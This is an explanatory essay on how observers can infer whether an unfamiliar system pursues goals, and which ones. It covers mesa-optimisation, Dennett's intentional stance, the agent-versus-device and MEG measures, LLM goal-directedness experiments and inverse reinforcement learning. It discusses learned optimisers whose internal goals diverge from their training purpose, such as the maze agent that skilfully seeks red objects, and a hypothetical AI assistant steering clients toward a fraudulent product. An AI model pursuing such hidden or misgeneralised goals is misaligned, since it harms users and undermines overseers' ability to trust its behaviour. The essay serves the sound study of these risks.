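# Can you trust an optimiser you did not build? Inferring the goals and beliefs of unfamiliar systems from outside

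## What is an optimiser, and what would trusting one involve?

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score high by some standard. A chess program that compares lines of play is an optimiser, and people are optimisers at least some of the time. Someone who meets an optimiser without knowing how it works may want to know its goals, its beliefs and what it will do next, and may have to infer these from outside. Philosophers, psychologists who study animals, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have each studied parts of this problem.

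The observer's position varies greatly between cases. Suppose a probe from another civilisation enters the solar system, changes course and begins to transmit. Nobody on Earth has met its makers or seen their plans. Or suppose a company trains a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, and uses it to answer customers. The company has every number inside the program and can run it as often as it likes, but cannot explain in any detail why it picks one word over another. Or suppose a biologist finds an unfamiliar animal that returns to the same pool each night, perhaps for water or prey, perhaps out of habit. The biologist cannot ask the animal anything, but knows roughly how animals come to be the way they are.

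### A robot in a corridor

A much simpler system is enough to define the terms. A robot stands in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a charging dock on square 5. At each moment it can step left, step right or stay. Anyone who watches for long enough sees that it steps right whenever it is on squares 1 to 4 and stays when it is on square 5.

The robot is a *system*, meaning something that takes in observations and produces actions. Its *policy* is the full rule linking what it observes to what it does, which here has five lines, one for each square. A *reward function* describes what a system wants by giving each situation and action a score, for instance 1 for staying on the dock and 0 for everything else. A *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann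 (2017) write this relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. They include all of an agent's rationality, irrationality and bias in the planner. A planner that looks five moves ahead turns the dock reward into the policy above, but one that looks only one move ahead does not, because every move from square 2 scores 0 and the robot has no reason to go right.

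A *world model* is a system's picture of what causes what. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, so a step right from square 3 reaches square 4 with probability 0.9. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) counts any estimate of such probabilities as a world model if its error stays within a stated bound. If the robot estimates the probability as 0.95, its world model has an error of 0.05 for that step.

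The survey *World Models* (2026) found no settled usage of the term "world model". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask whether some simple function maps the network's internal state onto a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. They do not require the network to predict the effects of actions. They also refuse to infer a world model from good performance. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, accept a model that an outsider can extract from the policy. It therefore helps to ask whether a claim about a world model concerns one inside the system or one merely implied by its policy.

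Even in the corridor, it is hard to tell what a robot wants from what it believes. A robot that wants to reach the dock but wrongly believes the dock is on square 1 will go left, and to a watcher it will look like a robot that wants to reach square 1.

### What makes something an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition of an optimiser that later writers on AI safety have most often used and disputed. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap, the paper's example of something that is not an optimiser, is good at keeping water in the bottle but runs no search. Its designer did the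 searching, through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody or something optimised it for, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. One corridor robot might simulate every sequence of five moves, add up the rewards and choose the sequence with the highest total. Another might look up its square in the five-line list. Only the first is an optimiser, even though both behave identically.

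In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger defended defining optimisers by their internal workings, even though nobody can apply that definition just by watching a system. A network that searches and a network that follows a bundle of rules of thumb can produce the same results in training and then behave very differently elsewhere. Hubinger argued that estimating which of them a training process will yield requires knowing what each looks like inside, because training favours some internal arrangements over others even when their behaviour is the same. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers know far more about behaviour than about internals. Hubinger granted both points. When asked how often trained networks are optimisers, he said "I have no idea" and guessed that most were not.

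That guess predates today's large language models, and some direct evidence has since appeared. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers examined its model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet. The model activated candidate rhymes before starting the line and then wrote towards one of them, although the researchers had expected it to choose word by word until the end of the line. When they suppressed the candidate "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This is planning, and it looks a good deal like search, but it covers only one line of verse, and a standard for choosing a rhyme is very different from a goal that persists across tasks.

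### Apparent and internal objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its *behavioural objective*. They define it as whatever would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. This definition leaves open how to treat an agent's mistakes and how to choose among rewards that fit equally well. Even a bottle cap has an objective in this thin sense, but it might be "1 for doing what it does, 0 otherwise", which is true but useless. The *internal objective* is the standard that a system uses in its own search. When training has produced the searching system, Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below", because the training process is itself an optimiser one level above.

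They illustrate the gap with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may skilfully navigate to the red objects.

We can sometimes predict what a system will do without knowing whether it has an internal objective. A tree grows much as if it were maximising the light on its leaves, so describing it that way predicts its growth well, whether or not anything in the tree compares one shape with another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Knowing the internal objective doesn't always improve predictions, either. A system may search using a world model that it learned in one environment, and in a strange environment that model may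 be so wrong that the system's actions no longer serve its objective.

The reply seems right for predictions in familiar conditions. It is weaker in unfamiliar ones, because a pattern in past behaviour does not by itself give a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Someone who knows which objective a system consults, and which world model it uses to do so, can predict trouble where the model is false, or where some doors are not red or some red things are not doors. Knowing only that the agent has always ended up at doors is not enough to make that prediction.

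*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more radical objection. It argues that neither behaviour nor internals can settle questions such as whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, unless we first decide what counts as a goal. A measure of goal-directedness would therefore show only how well some formal model fits the system. The paper is right that goals can be described at different levels of detail, and this applies to internal objectives as much as to apparent ones. But some descriptions are still better than others, because they lead to different predictions. If someone swaps the cheese, a mouse that wants this piece may act differently from one that wants any piece, and an observer who must rely on the mouse needs to predict correctly what it will do.

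Reading a system's internal objective also requires interpretation. Filan described a badly written program that stores the length of a path as "my_utility" and passes it to a function named "my_maximizer", which actually minimises it, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger concluded that the program's objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that a tool that revealed the names but not the workings would mislead an investigator.

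### Why a trained model counts as unbuilt

A language model belongs with the probe, even though it has makers, because nobody wrote the trained network. The makers choose an architecture, which is the general layout of the network, along with a body of data and a training procedure. The network holds billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The procedure runs the network on examples, scores the output, works out which small change to each parameter would improve the score, makes the changes and repeats, which leaves a set of parameters that scored well.

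In ordinary software, such as a food-delivery app, a customer can tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and contrasted it with AI models, which his colleague Chris Olah describes as "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the developer's choices to a gardener's choice of species, water, sunlight and trellis, which determine roughly where a plant grows but not its exact shape.

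"Unbuilt" here means that the observer has no design to consult. An engineer who wants to know what a strut in a bridge is for can look at the drawings. For a trained network, there are no drawings of the part that matters, only a record of the conditions under which it formed. The probe may well have had drawings, but the astronomers can't get them, so they are in much the same position as the company, except that the company knows the conditions under which its network formed.

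### What an observer can get hold of

Watching a system gives samples of its policy in whatever situations happen to arise, while experimenting means changing the situation on purpose. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a classic experiment from animal psychology, in which a rat learns where to find water in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops visiting the old place, psychologists take that as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, habit is the better explanation. The biologist could try something similar by covering the pool and opening another nearby. Experimenting on the probe may be unwise, and there is only one probe.

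*Asking* is easy with a language model, impossible with the animal, and possible with the probe only if we share a language. Even a fluent answer may be inaccurate. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. *Inspecting* the network, they found two parallel computations, one estimating the approximate sum and the other determining its last digit. The remaining method is *knowing the origin*, which for an animal means its evolutionary history and for a model its data and training. Naomi Saphra, who studies the insides of language models, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the field should learn from evolutionary biology.

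Auditors of AI systems classify much the same evidence by the access needed to obtain it. *Black-box access* lets an investigator give inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* also lets them read or alter the internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists "outside-the-box" access separately, covering code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, place training data under white-box access. They also add a grey-box category for a firm that rents a model and holds its logs and instructions but not its parameters.

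Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs with the assistant's actions and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it must build a substitute model and reason from that, with much less confidence in the result. It is better to treat knowledge of a system's origin separately from access to its internals, since an investigator may have either without the other. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that some investigators have a model's parameters but none of its training data.

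### Rival explanations, and trust

Sometimes all this evidence is not enough to decide between hypotheses. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* when they predict exactly the same observations, so no such observation can decide between them. Four hypotheses about the corridor robot fit everything a watcher has seen, but their predictions begin to differ when an experimenter moves the dock to square 1.

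| Hypothesis about the robot | Dock on square 5 | Dock moved to square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It searches for a route to the dock | Goes right | Goes left |
| It scores the dock at −1 and picks the lowest-scoring plan | Goes right | Goes left |
| It searches for a route to square 5 | Goes right | Goes right |
| It looks up its square in a stored list | Goes right | Goes right |

One experiment rules out half of the hypotheses, whichever way the robot goes. If it goes right, inspecting it could still show whether it uses a search or a list. If it goes left, the remaining hypotheses are harder to tell apart. A robot that seeks the dock and a robot that hates the dock but always chooses what it hates most will act alike wherever anyone puts the dock, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such pairs exist for any policy. An observer may think the perverse robot far less probable from the start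 (a probability held before the observations is a *prior*), but the robot's behaviour is no evidence for that opinion.

A property is *identifiable* when the available observations, given stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. The assumptions matter as much as the observations. If we assume that the robot picks the plans it scores highest, a move to the left shows that it wants the dock and not square 5. Without that assumption, the robot could have made the same move whether it likes the dock or loathes it.

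To trust a system is to rely on it in situations where nobody has observed it. This kind of trust does not require the system to have goodwill, and people place it in bottle caps every day. It is also a matter of degree. There is always some *shift*, a difference between the environment where a system was observed and the one where it will act, even if only the date has changed. Filan asked Hubinger why statistical theorems that limit how far performance can drop on new examples are not enough. Hubinger answered that the theorems assume the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and that in practice they do not.

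Observational equivalence makes trust hazardous. "It goes to doors" and "it goes to red things" both fit every maze in the record, so anyone who relies on the agent to reach blue doors is betting that the first description is right. More is at stake with an optimiser than with a bottle cap. A cap used in the wrong conditions just leaks, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may keep all its skill and use it to reach red objects. Continued training can correct such an agent afterwards, but Hubinger's point was that the agent acts in each new situation before training can correct it, and some mistakes leave no chance for correction.

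## How can you tell that a system is pursuing a goal at all?

Asking which goal a system has assumes that it has one. Many things reliably move towards an end state without pursuing a goal. A dropped stone reaches the ground every time, much as the agent in the maze reaches a door every time, but nobody thinks the stone is trying to get there. An observer who can see only behaviour needs some way to distinguish systems that pursue goals from those that do not.

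Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, posed a hard version of the problem. A traveller on an alien planet finds a machine with heavy currents running through superconducting cables and dozens of gears that mesh perfectly. The traveller has no idea what the machine is for, yet it seems obvious that something designed it. This is puzzling because a thing is well designed only by some standard, and the traveller doesn't know what that standard is.

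Yudkowsky answered that the parts solve problems that arise under many different goals. Gears carry force from one place to another, and most random shapes turned against each other would jam or fly apart. Hard metal keeps its form, which is useful to anyone whose goals stay the same over time. The traveller can recognise these solutions without knowing what they ultimately serve, but only by assuming that alien goals have some regularity. An alien whose goals changed at random from moment to moment would have no use for durable machines. A traveller who expected no regularity in alien goals would have to think a patch of dust as likely to be designed as the gears.

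This resembles the watchmaker argument, which infers a divine designer from the intricacy of living things, as one infers a watchmaker from a watch. Yudkowsky replied that the argument was right that organisms are highly optimised and wrong only in naming God as the cause. Natural selection made eyes and wings without a mind or plan, so the traveller may infer an optimising process but not yet an engineer. The reply works, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The machine, like a bottle cap, is evidence that something optimised it, but it may or may not pursue anything itself.

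The inference also depends on knowing what nature produces unaided, which is hard even on Earth. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram notes that archaeologists can find it extremely difficult to tell whether an arrangement of soil or rocks is an artefact. They compare it with known examples, or check whether it lines up with the landscape in a way that might reveal a purpose. Wolfram also suggests that if a system follows the simplest possible rule for producing some effect, such as doubling its input, somebody may have built it to produce that effect. But a blind search through simple rules would find the same rule, and such a search could occur in nature.

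### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine printed its move, which is possible in principle but would take far too long. From the *design stance*, they would follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, they would work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it.

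Each step up this ladder makes prediction easier but adds a way to be wrong. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction is worthless and only physics will help. The intentional stance fails in such cases too, and also whenever a working system is badly designed for its goal.

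We cannot take the design stance toward a system we did not build, and its physics is usually too complicated to follow. Dennett thought the intentional stance would be useful in such cases if we also had some reason to expect good design. He imagined a distant planet full of creatures quite unlike us. If natural selection had shaped them, we could work out what threatens and sustains them, and then credit them with roughly the beliefs and desires that would help them survive. Without natural selection, as with a probe of unknown make, an observer loses the main reason for expecting any particular goal.

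The intentional stance risks explaining too much. Dennett considers a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett answers that they add no predictive power, because we already knew it would and chose its desires to fit. A system is a candidate for having goals only if supposing that it has them lets us predict more than we otherwise could.

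Dennett argues that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact, so goals do not depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could compute the path of every particle in a human body would not need the stance to predict people, any more than we need it for lecterns. But a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. Martians who saw only particles would not see what these cases have in common.

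### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They set the design stance aside and consider an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. They call the system a *device* when the observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when the observer describes it by the reward function it maximises. Any system can be described either way, so the observer compares how probable each description makes the observed behaviour.

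Since there are many possible devices, the observer gives each a prior weight, asks how probable each makes the behaviour, and takes the weighted average. Call this average M_d. The observer does the same for agents, averaging over the goals they might have and over how often they make mistakes, and calls the result M_g. If devices and agents start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

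Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they allowed were the four balloons. A device reacts to its *context*, meaning the kind of cell in front of it and the last move it made. With four possible moves in each of 24 contexts, there are about 280 trillion fixed rules a device could follow.

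For example, suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. An agent seeking the red balloon with error rate ε would do this with probability (1 − ε)^10, which averages to 1/11 if every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Red is one of four possible goals, so M_g is 1/44, or about 0.023, ignoring the small contributions of the other goals.

The device likelihood depends on how the moves fall into contexts. If all ten moves are the same and occur in one context, as when the triangle crosses an empty floor in a straight line, the device formula gives 3! × 10!/13!, or about 0.0035. The probability of an agent is then about 0.87. If the route winds instead, so that the ten moves fall into five contexts, with the same move made twice in each, every context contributes 3! × 2!/5!, or one tenth, and M_d falls to 0.00001. The probability of an agent then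 rises above 0.999. A single goal, the red balloon, explains all ten moves, whereas a device needs a separate instruction for each context, and the observer has no reason to expect those instructions to lead to a balloon.

The figure of 0.87 for a straight line seems too high, since a ball rolling across a floor would get the same figure if a balloon happened to be directly ahead. One reason is the even starting odds. If the observer had begun by assuming that one moving thing in a hundred is an agent, the straight line would leave the probability at about 6 per cent, while the winding route would still raise it to about 96 per cent. The other reason is that the list of devices gives no special weight to "keep going the same way", although anyone who has seen a ball roll would. An observer with a poor set of mechanical explanations will mistake too many things for agents.

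The trajectories that Orseau and colleagues tested mostly scored as one would hope. The scores shown here are negative natural logarithms of the two likelihoods, so a lower score means a higher likelihood, and a gap of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
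| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the wall-follower's behaviour. A casual watcher might well say that it wants to avoid walls, but that adds nothing to the explanation. The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to do so now and then. Without that allowance, its agent score is 92.1, and the same behaviour looks like that of a device.

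For the random walk, the formula gives the device description a probability of about 92 per cent. But guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method only compares the two descriptions with each other, so it can strongly favour one even when both predict poorly. A high probability for either therefore means little until someone has checked that the favoured description predicts well on its own.

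To avoid an arbitrary list of devices, the observer could consider every device that a computer program can describe, giving more weight to shorter programs. Orseau and colleagues discuss this option. But one such program can contain a planner, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding no more than the length of the planner to its description. This limits the advantage of the agent description, however much behaviour the observer sees. If the observer also penalises devices for long computation, the comparison may favour agents too much, because their planning is not penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a handicap to compensate. The gap between the two hypotheses therefore depends partly on how the observer chooses these weights and penalties.

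A high agent probability is also not evidence of an optimiser in the sense used so far. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contains a network that can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary values, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Orseau and colleagues consider the intentional stance very well suited to the network, even though it only reacts.

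### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which compares a goal with chance instead of with a device. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

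The reward function under test gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its goal and skill, and it lets an incompetent mouse count as a cheese-seeker. They then pick the policy that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour. Here, that policy finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

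That policy's average log-probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss would get ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never went wrong would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so ten choices among four moves could score as much as 13.9.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the rewards leaves the score unchanged, and that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also gets 0.69. They defend this result by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, and they add that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding cheese from seeking it.

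MEG compares behaviour only with chance, so a high score rules out luck but not a simple mechanism. Imagine instead a clockwork mouse that always rolls left. It scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese, since it finds it only half the time, but it gets the full 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. Orseau and colleagues would at least weigh that goal against the rule "roll left".

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a corner without going over a cliff while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its MEG score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell, because more policies could now succeed, which made success weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they let the program search for the best-fitting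 goal, because the agent had been heading for the nearest target squares, and reaching those squares fitted its path better than the goal it had been given.

So the best-fitting goal need not be the true one, and much depends on which goals the observer tests. Every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards performing exactly the actions it performs, which is the same problem as with the lectern. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A system may also pursue a goal that nobody tested, in which case its score will be misleadingly low. Scores also depend on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

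### Not trying and not being able

A mouse that misses the cheese may be indifferent to it, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Both Orseau's calculation and MEG tend to mark such a mouse down either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by asking how fully a model uses the capabilities it has. Their measure is

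(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance).

Suppose a tower of two randomly picked blocks is 15 cm high on average. A model that measured the blocks as carefully as it could would build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers actually average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A weak model that does its best can score 1 without ever building the tallest tower.

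It is difficult to find out what a model could do if it tried, so Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy. To test measuring separately, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block. They then used its errors on that simpler test in a simulation to predict how tall its towers would be if it tried. Other tasks asked for two towers as equal in height as possible, sometimes in an environment that scrambled one action in five and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

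Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None appeared to use its full capabilities on the tower task or on the task that combined all the parts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their results are uncertain. The models usually fell short through lack of care. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a worse tower than it could have.

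Effort and performance did diverge. No model was perfect at planning two equal towers and then building them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high for goal-directedness because they built about as well as they did when building was tested separately. Two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models followed building instructions almost flawlessly in the separate test but did no better than the rest on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement fell well short of closing the gap.

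These models are old, and their scores should not be applied to their successors. The consistent ranking is more interesting, since it suggests that the measure captures something about a model beyond one task with blocks. But that could be a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to be brief and to finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early would get the same score whether it pursues the tower-building goal weakly or pursues brevity strongly.

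*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigated text mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, which is good evidence that it was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key, which it no longer needed, in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

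The system may have wanted the key, since the instructions had explained what keys do and it could have inferred that the key mattered. A measure that tests only for the goal square records these moves as errors, while one that also lists "collect keys" might record a second, weaker goal. The 17 per cent figure is consistent with both readings.

### A conversation with a storm

Every measure so far starts from goals that a human observer could think of. In the Wolfram Institute's 2022 essay *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a spacecraft finding a planet covered in complicated swirling patterns, like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The craft sends a probe to make contact, and the pattern changes slightly. The craft studies the change and sends another probe, and before long the two seem to be in conversation. The craft then flies to Earth and sends a radio signal,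 and a mobile-phone tower replies. In both cases, a physical process turns an input into an output.

Wolfram holds that a storm's processing is as sophisticated as ours. He infers this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the thesis that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. He is therefore willing to call the weather an alien intelligence, though he grants that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to it.

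One can doubt the principle and still accept the warning about evidence. Complicated responses do not show that a system is pursuing a goal, since a storm will change in complicated ways when poked whether or not it has one. A list of prime numbers would not prove intelligence either, though people often suggest it would, because Wolfram notes that a vast range of simple systems can generate primes. A storm that kept returning to the same latitude by a different route whenever the craft pushed it away would be better evidence, much as the winding path in the grid world was better evidence than the straight one. Even then, the observer would have to rule out a simple restoring force, like the one that returns a marble to the bottom of a bowl.

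The storm example also raises the worry that a system could have a goal we would not recognise. Wolfram observes that people attribute a purpose to a system only when describing the purpose is simpler than describing the behaviour, and that what counts as simple depends on the observer's concepts. The digits of π have a short description in traditional mathematics but usually look patternless outside it, so someone who had never encountered π would see no purpose in a machine that produced them. Orseau's observer has the same weakness, because its prior over goals depends on the concepts of whoever chooses it.

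Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They have doubts about how finely to describe a mouse's goal, and they also offer cases in which a mouse pursuing a goal would behave just like an aimless one. If the maze contains no cheese, no path is better than another for finding it. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole moves no differently from one that doesn't. They also imagine two mice in one maze. When the first moves away from the cheese, the second must decide whether the first is bluffing or can't smell the cheese, and that depends on what each expects of the other. The calculations soon become too large to carry out.

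MEG gives zero in the cases without cheese or with a black hole, which is correct as a measure of how much the behaviour reveals. These cases are therefore weaker objections than they seem, and putting cheese in the maze resolves them. The two mice are a more serious problem, because probes, companies and language models all deal with others who react to them. A measure that treats those others as a passive part of the environment may score a bluff as incompetence.

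Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper argument starts from the premise that several descriptions of a system's goals can predict its behaviour equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) supports this premise with formal work. It treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent. How well a description fits can still be objective. Dennett allowed that two rival schemes might predict a person about equally well, but held that whether they do is a matter of fact.

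If the critics are right, the measures cannot show that a system has a goal inside it. They can still support a weaker kind of claim. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), for example, examines what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leaves open whether it is one. For the winding path, the claim would be that, given these four goals, these devices and this grid, the ten moves favour an agent over a device by about 2,300 to 1. Anyone can check the arithmetic, add a missing goal, or propose a simpler mechanism and see whether the odds hold up. They can also hold back the last few moves and test whether the favoured description predicts them, though this test would not be useful for the lectern.

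A low score supports a much weaker conclusion than a high one. After a long exchange with the storm, the spacecraft's crew could report only that no goal they had tried predicted its behaviour better than fluid dynamics did. The storm might still have had a goal they had not tried.

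## How much does behaviour reveal about what a system wants?

Once an observer has decided that a system pursues some goal, the obvious way to find out which goal is to work backwards from what the system does. A shopper who chooses tea over coffee at the same price apparently prefers tea. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*, and Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer choice on them. The theory assumes that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a workable approximation in many cases but warn against relying on it too heavily, because someone who misses a goal within reach did not necessarily want to miss it. Similarly, if a manipulative advertisement gets people to buy a product, a program that learns tastes from purchases will infer that they like it, even if they don't.

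*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the idea to behaviour that unfolds over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a learning program finds a policy that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach machines tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward function. It always requires an assumption about how the system chooses its actions, usually that it acts optimally or nearly so.

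A system's behaviour can leave its goals ambiguous for several reasons, some more serious than others. Two possible reward functions may differ only in their units. The system may never have faced a choice that would distinguish between two goals. Or the observer may not know how the system turns its goals into actions, and observing more behaviour does not resolve that ambiguity.

### Units, and too few choices

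Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that gets a reward for each state it arrives in and always acts optimally. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment, because subtracting 1 from every reward and dividing by 3 never changes which option is best. This ambiguity is harmless, so Amin and Singh count a reward function as identified once the observer knows it apart from this kind of shifting and rescaling.

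Their definition has to make an exception for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Anything such an agent does is optimal, so it might happen to behave just like an agent that wants something. No experiment can rule this out, so the definition allows a method to give any answer about an indifferent agent.

Ambiguity from observing a system in too few environments matters more, but an experimenter can reduce it. The corridor robot that goes right to its dock may value only the dock, or it may value each square slightly more than the one before. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function as fully as possible.

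The corridor shows why so few choices can be enough. Suppose we know that the robot values the dock most, at 1, and square 1 least, at 0. We offer it a choice between staying on square 4 permanently and a gamble with equal chances of putting it permanently on the dock or on square 1. If it gambles, square 4 is worth less than 0.5 to it, and the next gamble can offer a one-in-four chance of the dock. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices determine the value of square 4 to within a thousandth.

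Few experimenters have this much freedom. A psychologist can rebuild a maze but cannot put a rat in just any situation, and astronomers can do very little to a probe. Amin and Singh show that when an experimenter is limited to a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the one that is expected to give the most information next is close to optimal. But the method relies on the agent choosing optimally. A robot that judged gambles badly would give ten misleading answers, leaving the observer with a precise but wrong number.

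### What an agent's mistakes give away

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the three assumptions about planners that researchers use most. Under all three, the agent *discounts* the future, multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step it has to wait.

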